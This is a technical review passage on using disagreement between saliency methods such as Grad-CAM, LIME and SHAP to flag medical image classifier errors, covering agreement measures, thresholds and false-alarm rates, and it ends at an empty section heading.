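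Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, compared pixels directly and got a worse result. They trained an InceptionV3 network on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest radiographs with their reports. They then measured the overlap between the most strongly highlighted pixels from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, varying how many pixels they kept. Overlap was consistently low, although they show the values only in a graph. A radiologist also rated explanations for 60 radiographs from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3, and most of the ratings for these three methods were 0. Some maps highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. If most maps look like this, low agreement is normal and does not single out any patient.

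Related methods also agree better on text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) used the Jaccard index, which is the IoU of two sets, to compare the words that different methods rated as most important. The mean index was 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, which both work by changing the input, but only 0.19 between SHAP and a method that combines gradients with the network's attention weights. However, related methods do not always agree better. In the malaria prototype of Bitew and colleagues, LIME and SHAP agreed less than either of the other two pairs of methods.

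| Source and network | Pair | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, ResNet-18 | LIME with Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of superpixels | 0.90 |
| Same | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of pixels | 0.001 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM with SHAP | Correlation of enrichment | 0.657 to 0.792 |
| Same | LIME with either | Correlation of enrichment | 0.063 to 0.454 |
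| Chapagai and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | LIME with SHAP | Correlation of enrichment | 0.508 to 0.615 |
| Same | Grad-CAM with either | Correlation of enrichment | 0.079 to 0.222 |
| *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* | SHAP with LIME | Jaccard index of words | 0.31 |
| Same | SHAP with attention and gradients | Jaccard index of words | 0.19 |

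### Causes of conflict and how to tell them apart

The two methods can disagree for at least five reasons: they measure different things, their maps differ in resolution, one relies on random samples, one is poorly suited to the network, or the model's evidence is ambiguous. The check is meant to find only ambiguous evidence. The other four would produce flags even if the evidence for that patient were clear.

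Two explanation methods can both be correct and still disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a score is $x_1 + 10x_2$, with $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 1$. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks more important because a small change in it has the larger effect. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 100 to $x_1$ and 10 to $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks more important because it contributed more to this particular score. Krishna and colleagues found this division in a neural network trained on criminal records. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but plain gradients and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly with each other. A developer can detect this cause by applying both methods to a linear model, where the right answer for each is known. If the methods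 conflict there, drawing more samples will not resolve the disagreement.

A difference in resolution can produce a low score even when both maps mark the same lesion. One cell of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024, while a round nodule 16 pixels across covers about 201. If Grad-CAM highlights exactly the cell that contains the nodule and Integrated Gradients highlights exactly the nodule, the IoU is 201/1,024, or about 0.20. The skin-lesion prototype would treat that as low agreement. The developer can test for this by summing the Integrated Gradients values within each grid cell and comparing the maps again. Positive and negative values may cancel in the sum, so the developer should decide in advance whether to keep the signs.

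Two maps with the same resolution may still not be comparable. On images of malaria-infected cells, Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared two methods that produce coarse maps, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and two that produce pixel-level maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For one of their networks, the coarse maps agreed in the centre of the parasite and differed near its outer boundary, a pattern that a clinician could understand. The pixel-level maps agreed and disagreed in specks scattered over the image. How much of the image each map highlights also matters. *SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) compared maps from a DenseNet with radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize, a public dataset released in 2022. On one radiograph with lung opacity, SHAP highlighted nearly the whole image. The IoU between such a map and any other is roughly the share of the image that the other map highlights,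 regardless of where the highlighting lies.

Some explanation methods use random sampling, so their results can vary between runs on the same image. Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, ran LIME five times on the same mammogram and got substantially different explanations. Kernel SHAP varied less between runs, and Grad-CAM gave the same map every time because it has no random step. They show this with example images but do not measure the variation. If two LIME maps of one mammogram differ as much as a LIME map and a Grad-CAM map do, the conflict with Grad-CAM may be only sampling noise. The developer can check this by rerunning the random method with a new seed.

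A method may also be poorly suited to the network's architecture. Grad-CAM depends on a final grid of features. A DenseNet computes the class score directly from the averages of that grid, whereas ViT-B/16 computes it from a separate summary vector. Chapagai and colleagues judged Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer and relied on LIME and SHAP instead. Adding a third method during development can reveal this problem, as it did here, but agreement between two methods does not prove that the third is wrong.

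The remaining cause of disagreement is real ambiguity in the model's evidence. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* describes an example from the general pathological conditions category in which the five methods shared no important words. It reports that when an abstract has no dominant clinical feature, the methods spread importance across minor grammatical words. A low agreement score may then be a useful sign that the classifier has little evidence to use. However, SHAP and LIME had a Jaccard index of 0.20 for one correctly classified abstract and 0.53 for another, so agreement can also vary widely between correct predictions.

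The developer can check an image for ambiguity by greying out the highlighted regions and running the classifier again. Suppose Grad-CAM marks region A and LIME marks region B. If the score stays high when either region is greyed out alone and falls only when both are, each region was enough by itself to support the diagnosis, and the disagreement would be reassuring. If the score falls below its threshold when either region is greyed out alone, the diagnosis depends on both, and a second look makes more sense. This test is imperfect because the classifier may respond unpredictably to greyed-out images, which are unlike those it was trained on.

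A disagreement between explanation methods can have several possible causes. In one example from Bitew and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP's attributions were diffuse. The mean IoU between the maps was 0.29, low enough to trigger a review. The classifier may have used the artefact, or it may have used the parasite, in which case Grad-CAM's map is wrong. The score would be the same either way, so the reviewer would have to find out which happened.

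### Agreement on a wrong answer

Using two explanation methods appeals for the same reason as asking two witnesses. If two independent witnesses each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong in only 1 of 82 cases, or about 1.2%. If the second witness just repeats the first one's answers, they always agree and are still wrong in 10% of cases.

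Both explanation methods describe how the same trained network arrived at the same score, so both would highlight the chest drain in the earlier pneumothorax example. The more faithful the methods are, the more reliably they will agree on this shortcut, which makes their disagreement less useful for detecting it.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that even separate development does not guarantee independent errors. Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In tests on a million inputs, individual versions rarely failed, but they failed together on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This was partly because different programmers had made equivalent mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. Grad-CAM and LIME are less independent than those programs, each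 of which calculated its own answer, because both methods depend on the same network and neither produces a second diagnosis.

*SHAMSUL* includes a radiograph on which LIME and Kernel SHAP highlighted some of the same irrelevant areas for lung opacity. Both marked parts of the lungs, but also the left shoulder and an artefact in that area, and Kernel SHAP marked the arm and neck as well. Grad-CAM marked nothing relevant. A check using LIME and SHAP would have counted the shoulder as agreement, while one using Grad-CAM with either of them would probably have raised a flag. The radiologists had outlined lung opacity on this image, so the finding was real. Alam and colleagues did not test whether the classifier had used the shoulder or whether LIME and SHAP, which both work by masking, had made the same mistake.

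For networks like DenseNet-121, the tie between the Grad-CAM map and the class score follows from a short calculation, which Chapagai and colleagues set out. Let each grid $A^k$ have $H \times W$ cells, and let $w_{kc}$ be the weight of grid $k$ for class $c$ and $b_c$ a constant called the bias. The class score is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}$$

The class activation map applies the same weights to each cell before any averaging:

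$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A^k_{uv}$$

Adding up its cells and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv} = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The cells of the map therefore sum to the number of cells times the difference between the class score and its bias. Grad-CAM gives the same map, divided by $HW$ and with negative cells set to zero. The gradient of $z_c$ with respect to any cell of grid $k$ is $w_{kc}/HW$, so the average gradient over the grid is also $w_{kc}/HW$. Grad-CAM weights each grid by this average, so the weighted sum is $M_c/HW$ before the negative cells are removed.

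Suppose a class activation map has only four cells, with the values 12, 0, −2 and −2. They sum to 8, so the score minus its bias is 8/4 = 2. Grad-CAM divides each value by 4 and sets the negatives to zero, so it displays 3, 0, 0 and 0. If the last two values were −6 each, the sum would be zero and the score would be lower by 2, but Grad-CAM would display the same map. It therefore shows the clinician only the evidence for the finding.

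The identity concerns the total, so the location of the highlighting can still carry information that the score does not. If the 12 moved to another cell, the score would stay the same and the overlap with a second map could change completely. But the second map often divides up the same total. Integrated Gradients and gradient-based SHAP values also add up, at least approximately, to the score minus a reference value. When Grad-CAM conflicts with either of these methods on a DenseNet, the two maps differ in how they divide the same score across the image, even if that score is wrong.

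### Tests with random weights and retrained networks

Two maps can also agree because neither depends much on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first is the random-weights experiment mentioned earlier, which randomises the layers one by one from output to input and compares each new map with the original. The second trains another network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. As they point out, if shuffling the diagnoses of a set of CT scans does not change an explanation, it cannot be explaining the relation between scan and diagnosis.

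Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were random. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues processed the map. When they kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they used absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers. In a conflict check that uses absolute values, two maps could therefore appear to agree only because both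 outline the anatomy.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. If each photograph contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whether the network is trained or random. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the test used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing or failing the test on ordinary photographs therefore proves little about how a method would perform on radiographs.

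The test can also be too easy to pass. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on 200 radiographs, and with a random final layer the mean correlation with the original Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. Both models' maps passed, even though the transformer's had little in common with LIME or SHAP. Passing shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly.

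A pair of explanation methods chosen for one version of a classifier may behave differently after the classifier is retrained. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained identical networks on MIMIC-CXR, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training images. The consistency of the explanations averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers.

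More recent studies have found similar shifts between and within networks. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three different networks to detect lung cancer on CT images. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25, although LIME used the same superpixels for all three. Poudel and Veksler measured disagreement between models, not between explanation methods as a conflict check does. The gap between the correlations is also less striking than it looks, because accurate networks with only two classes to choose from will nearly always give similar outputs. Poudel and Veksler do not report how well two LIME runs on the same network agree, so sampling noise may explain part of the low correlation between explanations.

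*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), cited above as *Position*, compares three networks' maps before and after fine-tuning, on 2,430 chest radiographs that all three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with a mean IoU of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable than InceptionV3's, at 0.690 against 0.643. For COVID-19 images on InceptionV3, the IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. So even among close relatives of Grad-CAM, the choice of method can decide which network looks more stable, and a developer who updates the classifier should test the pair again.

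### A procedure for selecting the pair

The developer can begin by measuring the noise of each method separately. This means running every method with a random step several times on the same images, with the network unchanged. If repeated maps from method A have a correlation of $r_A$ with one another, and those from method B a correlation of $r_B$, random noise alone limits the correlation that can be expected between A and B to about

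$$\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

This standard result in measurement theory assumes that the noise in the two methods is unrelated. Suppose repeated LIME maps correlate with each other at 0.5 and repeated Grad-CAM maps, which do not vary, at 1. The limit on the correlation between the two methods is then 0.71, and a threshold of 0.8 would flag nearly every case. Averaging four LIME runs would raise the correlation between repeated LIME maps to 0.8 and the limit to 0.89. But LIME took Balve and Hendrix 50.5 seconds per mammogram, so four runs would take more than three minutes. Kernel SHAP took 4.48 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.29.

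The developer should next run the randomization tests on the hospital's own classifier and type of image. The maps should be processed exactly as they will be in the finished check, because Integrated Gradients can pass with signed values and fail with absolute ones. A method whose maps hardly change when the weights are random is unsuitable for the check, even if it agrees well with other methods.

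Maps from the remaining methods need a common resolution before they can be compared. The developer can average them over the same grid or superpixels, but this blurs the maps, which may itself raise agreement. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that model judgments of image authenticity, suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps may contribute to the high correlations between them. Two blurred maps centred on the chest will overlap whatever the diagnosis. As a control, the developer can compare one patient's Grad-CAM map with another patient's LIME map. If these agree almost as much as two maps of the same patient, the score mostly reflects where the chest lies in the image.

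The developer should compare pairs only after that, by computing each pair's failure-detection AUROC on predictions known to be right or wrong. High average agreement is no reason to prefer a pair, because closely related methods rarely conflict. The developer should then confirm the best result on images not used in the selection, since a pair can score well by chance. For example, five methods form ten pairs, and with 10 wrong and 90 right predictions, the AUROC of a worthless pair has a standard error of about 0.10. If the ten results were independent, the best of ten worthless pairs would reach about 0.65 by chance. If the selected pair's AUROC falls to 0.5 on the new images, the developer has no evidence that its conflicts point to errors, whatever threshold is used.

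## Scoring conflict, setting the threshold and counting false alarms

After choosing two explanation methods, a developer must decide how to score the agreement between each pair of maps and how low a score should trigger a review. These choices can change whether a patient's case is reviewed. For the same LIME and SHAP maps of malaria parasites, Bitew and colleagues found a mean IoU of 0.54 and a mean rank correlation of 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pair with these average scores would pass on IoU but fail on rank correlation.

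### Preparing the maps

The two maps first need the same number of pixels. Chapagai and colleagues stretch the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the radiograph by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The stretched DenseNet map has 102,400 values but only 100 independent ones, so almost any correlation will appear significant in a test that treats every pixel as a separate observation. A developer can instead average the finer map over the coarse grid, but the result then depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after averaging. If half the pixels in a cell are 5 and half are −5, averaging first gives 0, while setting the negative values to zero first gives 2.5.

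A negative value means the pixel lowered the score for the finding. Chapagai and colleagues discard these values, rather than keeping the signs or taking absolute values as Adebayo and colleagues did. A pixel at −0.8 counts as background if the software discards negatives, as strong evidence if it takes absolute values, and as the bottom of the ranking if it keeps the signs. Grad-CAM has already set its negative values to zero, so it makes sense to do the same with the second map. This can leave both maps empty when nothing in the image supports the finding, and the IoU is then zero divided by zero. In that case, *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) uses the value expected by chance. A clinic might prefer to flag these cases, but the developer has to choose a rule before one occurs.

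Explanation methods also use different units. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a paper on models that predict where people look, lists three ways to put maps on a common scale: rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, or divide by the sum. A single extreme pixel can distort the first method. If ordinary values run from 0 to 10 and one faulty pixel has a value of 100, the 10 becomes 0.1, and a rule that keeps pixels above 0.5 keeps only the faulty one. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the pixels avoids this problem because none of the three methods changes how the pixels rank.

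Bitew and colleagues use such a rule and keep the top 25% of each map. Kanamugire and Djoumessi keep the pixels that lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the map's own mean, usually with $k = 1$. For normally distributed values, this would keep 16% of the pixels, and their alternative settings of 0.5 and 2 would keep 31% and 2.3%. Real maps are not normally distributed, so the size of the region changes from image to image. Kanamugire and Djoumessi also apply this kind of threshold to the difference between two maps to mark where the methods disagree. This shows where the differences lie but not how large they are, because the threshold shrinks along with the differences. Two nearly identical maps can therefore show as much disagreement as two unrelated ones.

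Ties can make a percentile rule fail. If superpixels with zero weight make up more than three quarters of a LIME map, the 75th percentile is also zero, and software that keeps pixels at or above the percentile will keep the whole image.

### Three measures of agreement

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of pixels kept from the two maps. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the values at pixel $i$, and $d_i$ the difference between that pixel's ranks in the two maps, with $n$ pixels in all. Then

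$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The middle formula is Spearman's rank correlation for maps without ties. When pixels tie, the program gives them their average rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

IoU depends only on which pixels the software keeps. It ignores their order and the distance between them, so two regions that just miss each other score 0, the same as two regions in opposite lungs. It also ignores pixels that neither map highlights. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical models, describes this as an advantage for medical data because shared absences would otherwise inflate the similarity.

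Spearman correlation uses every pixel but ignores the size of the differences. Suppose one method gives four patches the values 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both put nearly all the weight on the same patch, yet the Spearman correlation is only 0.20, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is above 0.99. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson correlation for this reason, after comparing explanations of text classifiers.

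Cosine similarity does use the size of the values and ignores only the overall scale of each map. Its weakness appears when all the values are positive, as in the following two maps of a 4 × 4 grid:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 13 & 10 & 2\\ 3 & 15 & 12 & 4\\ 5 & 14 & 11 & 6\\ 7 & 16 & 8 & 9\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 & 13 & 2\\ 3 & 12 & 15 & 4\\ 5 & 11 & 14 & 6\\ 7 & 16 & 8 & 9\end{pmatrix}$$

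The four strongest cells of $A$ make up its second column. Three of the four strongest cells of $B$ are in the third column, and only the cell with the value 16 belongs to both sets. Together the sets cover seven cells, so the IoU is 1/7, or 0.14. The values are also the ranks, and six cells differ by three ranks between $A$ and $B$, so $\sum d_i^2 = 54$ and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 324/4080$, or 0.92. The cosine is 1,469/1,496, or 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.5, only a check based on IoU would flag this case.

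The size of the sets matters as much as the choice of measure. If the software kept seven cells from each map instead of four, the two sets would be identical and the IoU would be 1. The measures can also disagree the other way. If $B$ had the same four strongest cells as $A$ but ranked the other twelve in reverse, the IoU would be 1 and the Spearman correlation 0.16. On a radiograph, where most pixels are background, a low Spearman correlation may mostly reflect differences in how the methods rank the background.

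For maps like these, the cosine would be 0.55 even if $B$ ranked all 16 cells in exactly the opposite order to $A$, so a cut-off of 0.5 would never produce a flag. Subtracting each map's mean first turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, which would be −1 in this case.

Unrelated maps get different scores on other measures. Feature agreement, one of six measures defined in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is the share of their top $k$ features that the two methods have in common. It is 1/4 in the grid example. Pairwise rank agreement, from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, is the share of all feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. In the grid example it is 111 of 120 pairs, or 0.93, but two unrelated maps would score about 0.5.

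A developer can find the zero point of any measure by scoring pairs of random maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) did this with 100 pairs and found mean scores below 0.04 for Spearman correlation and for two measures of visual structure. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the images. A low SSIM is hard to interpret, however. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated noise minimises the expected size of SSIM, so a noisy map will score low against almost any other map.

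Measures also give conflicting results on real images. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared explanation maps with recordings of where people looked in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. They converted both to distributions that sum to 1 and scored them by three measures. For the Vision Mamba network design, the explanation and the gaze covered nearly the same area, but the linear correlation between them was close to zero. A developer who reports only one measure could describe such maps as either agreeing or conflicting, depending on the measure chosen.

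### Chance and ceiling values of IoU

An IoU score needs two reference points: what unrelated maps would score, and the highest score the sizes of the regions allow. Suppose two unrelated regions cover shares $p$ and $q$ of the image. A given pixel lies in both with probability $pq$ and in at least one with probability $p + q - pq$. The IoU by chance is therefore about

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{2-p} \ \text{ when } p = q$$

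Chung and colleagues prove that this is the exact average if the pixels are independent of each other. At 25% it is 0.25/1.75, or 0.14, the same as the grid example's score.

The IoU of two regions cannot exceed $p/q$, where $p$ is the smaller region's share of the image and $q$ is the larger region's share. This is because the overlap is at most the area of the smaller region, and the combined area is at least that of the larger one. For example, regions that cover 5% and 25% of the image score at most 0.20, even if one lies entirely inside the other.

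| Shares of the image covered | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 25% and 25% | 0.14 | 1 |
| 67% and 67% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5% and 25% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A cut-off of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted until the developer fixes the sizes of the regions. Two regions that each cover 25% of the image reach it only if they share two thirds of their pixels. Unrelated regions of 67% reach it by chance, and regions of 5% and 25% cannot reach it at all. The skin-lesion prototype of Hagiwara and colleagues kept pixels above a fixed value, so the region sizes could vary. If Integrated Gradients typically left 5% of the image and Grad-CAM 25%, a typical image could not have reached their cut-off of 0.4.

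The same arithmetic affects comparisons with an expert's annotation. Bitew and colleagues count a map as supporting a prediction when its IoU with the box around the parasite is at least 0.50. Their maps always cover 25% of the picture, so no map can count as support when the box covers less than 12.5% or more than 50% of it. They acknowledge that the score depends on the size of the box. They also report a baseline of 0.25 for a "uniform random-map", which is too high for random regions that cover 25% of the picture. Such regions would average less than 0.25 with any box smaller than the whole picture, and about 0.14 with a box that covers a quarter of it. A constant map could explain the figure. Its pixels all have the same value, so the software might keep the whole picture, which would have an IoU of 0.25 with a box that covers a quarter of it.

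Subtracting the chance value, as Chung and colleagues suggest, makes scores from regions of different sizes easier to compare. The mean IoU across the three pairs in the malaria study was 0.58, which is 0.44 above chance. However, the chance value is only a rough guide for explanation maps because highlighted pixels come in clumps. Two unrelated clumps usually don't overlap at all but sometimes overlap a lot, and both tend to be near the middle of a picture cropped around a parasite.

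A developer can also avoid relying on one region size. *LEMON* (2026) averages the IoU between a heatmap and radiologists' ellipses over a range of percentiles. A conflict check could do the same with two heatmaps, provided that the chance value is averaged over the same percentiles. For regions of 10%, 25% and 50%, the chance value would be 0.18.

### Setting the cut-off

A fixed threshold is the easiest choice because it requires no local data. Bitew and colleagues fixed their thresholds before evaluating the test images, so they could not pick the values that gave the best result. They still call the thresholds heuristic, and they repeated the analysis with IoU thresholds from 0.30 to 0.60 and with regions covering 10% to 30% of the image. With a fixed threshold, however, the number of cases a clinic has to review depends on the distribution of agreement scores, which can change with the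 network, the scanner and the patients.

A clinic can choose a cut-off based on how many cases it can review. It runs the check on recent images, for which it needs no diagnoses, and sorts the agreement scores. If it can review 10% of cases, it sets the cut-off at the 10th percentile. With 200 images, the actual review rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so rates between 6% and 14% would be unsurprising. This rule controls only the workload, and would flag 10% of cases even if every prediction were right.

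If a clinic keeps its old cut-off after buying a new scanner, and the new images lower all the agreement scores, the number of reviews could rise several-fold. If it recalculates the cut-off, the workload stays the same, but a real deterioration may go unnoticed. If the classifier's error rate rises to 20%, a clinic that reviews 10% of cases can catch at most half of the errors, even if the score flags only errors.

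Setting the cut-off to reach a target catch rate requires local cases in which the classifier was wrong. Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a known coverage, can supply the calculation. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) applies it to a classifier that judges whether software has aligned an X-ray correctly with a three-dimensional scan. The threshold there covers 90% of a labelled calibration set, and it applies to the classifier's output. The same idea carries over to agreement scores. The clinic takes the scores of $n$ known wrong predictions, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

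$$\lceil 0.9\,(n+1)\rceil$$

as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next wrong prediction comes from the same population, the chance that its score is at or below the cut-off is at least 90%.

This requires at least nine errors, and with exactly nine the cut-off is the highest of their scores. If 5% of predictions are wrong, the clinic has to establish the correct diagnosis for about 180 images to find nine errors. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and with nine errors about one clinic in ten would end up with a true catch rate below 77%. With 99 errors, which would take about 2,000 labelled images, the standard deviation of the catch rate falls to three percentage points. The method does not limit false alarms. If agreement is unrelated to correctness, the only way to catch 90% of errors is to flag about 90% of all cases.

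The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes, and a threshold tuned at one site can perform very differently at another. Chapagai and colleagues tuned their thresholds for positive calls on NIH radiographs, using the median of the best values from 25 random resamples for stability. With the same threshold, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8%, or one case in 121, at Stanford Hospital. It still ranked the Stanford radiographs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but nearly all the scores for edema were below the threshold. Sensitivity rose for some other findings. For example, the transformer detected 49.5% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford.

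These thresholds apply to class scores, but a cut-off on agreement between maps can fail in the same way, because a shift in all the agreement scores changes the number of flags even if the order of the cases stays the same. Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use. Re-tuning to a target catch rate requires collecting a new set of errors after every major change of scanner or patient population.

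### Counting false alarms

Once the cut-off is in place, the workload depends on the error rate $e$, the catch rate $c$ and the false alarm rate $f$. Among $N$ predictions, the check flags $ceN$ wrong ones and $f(1-e)N$ correct ones, which gives the earlier formula for flag precision, $ce/(ce + f(1-e))$. Dividing the flagged errors by the false alarms instead gives the odds that a flag is right:

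$$\frac{\text{flag precision}}{1-\text{flag precision}} = \frac{c}{f}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}$$

Suppose a hypothetical clinic has 1,000 images and its classifier gets 5% of them wrong. This example uses the 40% catch rate and 28.5% false alarm rate implied by the counts in the malaria study.

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 271 | 291 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 679 | 709 |
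| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The clinic would catch 20 errors, miss 30 and do 271 needless reviews. Flag precision is 6.9%, so a reviewer would open 14 or 15 flagged cases for every error found. At two minutes per case, the 291 reviews would take nearly ten hours. Reviewing 291 images at random would take the same time and find about 15 errors, five or six fewer than the check.

The ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate, $c/f$, is 1.4 here. It would have to be 19 for half of the flags to be right at this error rate, which means a false alarm rate of about 2% if the catch rate stays at 40%. A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse. At an error rate of 1%, the same check would catch four errors and produce 282 false alarms in 1,000 cases.

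The false alarm count also depends on whether the check runs once per image or once per finding. On the NIH evaluation data, the DenseNet of Chapagai and colleagues made 9,296 positive calls on 4,779 radiographs, or about two for each radiograph that had any. Suppose both calls on a radiograph are correct and each has a 28.5% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.715^2$, or 49%, so about half of such patients would need a review.

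### Noise and blur in the image

Poor image quality can raise the false alarm rate without making the predictions wrong. Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested this indirectly on photographs of single blood cells. For each of four networks, they selected 100 images that the network had classified correctly, half infected with malaria and half healthy, and damaged them in three ways, each at six levels of severity. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel, as a poor sensor does. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, as transmission errors do. Blur imitates an out-of-focus microscope.

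Predictions often stayed correct when damage to the images lowered the network's confidence. With 5% salt-and-pepper noise, EfficientNet-B0 still classified all 100 images correctly, but its mean confidence fell from 0.965 to 0.870. With 20% noise, MobileNetV3 classified 99 images correctly, and its mean confidence fell from 0.974 to 0.882.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi measured the effect on explanations by computing the Spearman correlation between the maps for the clean and damaged images. For Grad-CAM, the correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild damage and fell steadily as the damage increased. With Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.05, the map still marked the same region, but more faintly and over a wider area. At 0.5, the highlighting was far from that region. Blur did less harm than noise, probably because it leaves the coarse shape of the parasite intact. None of the four explanation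 methods remained reliable under severe damage. The maps could also become unreliable at noise levels plausible in a small clinic, often while the predictions remained correct.

This experiment compared each method with itself, so it did not measure conflict between two methods. If noise changes the two maps in unrelated ways, the correlation between them should be roughly their correlation on clean images multiplied by each map's correlation with its own clean version. In the malaria study by Bitew and colleagues, Grad-CAM and LIME had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.57 on undamaged images. If noise left each map with a correlation of 0.9 to its clean version, the correlation between the maps would fall to about 0.57 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.46. A check with a cut-off of 0.5 would then flag the average image from a noisy microscope, even if every diagnosis were right. Noise could also push both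 maps towards the same artefact, and their agreement might then hold or even rise.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that clinics with poor imaging conditions should not use explanation maps as a second check on the diagnosis. A map can still look convincing after it has stopped reflecting the evidence, and the clinician has no sign of the change. They propose two other triggers for mandatory review: low confidence, and high noise measured by a simple program that examines only the image. Both require less computation than a second explanation. They favour confidence because, in their reading, confidence falls before accuracy does and so gives an early warning.

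That holds for much of the mild damage but not for the worst. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the vision transformer classified only 57% of images correctly, yet its mean confidence was 0.826. ResNet-18 classified 73% correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.854. Kanamugire and Djoumessi define confidence as the probability given to the true class, but the transformer's 0.826 cannot fit that definition. With only two classes, a wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so the mean could not exceed 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.785. The figure is more likely the confidence in whichever class the network chose, which is also the only kind a clinic can observe.

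A clinic that reviewed only cases with a confidence below 0.8 could therefore miss many of the transformer's errors under heavy noise. A separate noise estimate would help most here because it does not depend on the classifier. Kanamugire and Djoumessi did not build or test either trigger, so there is no catch rate or false alarm rate to compare with those of a conflict check.

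## How many wrong predictions the flag catches

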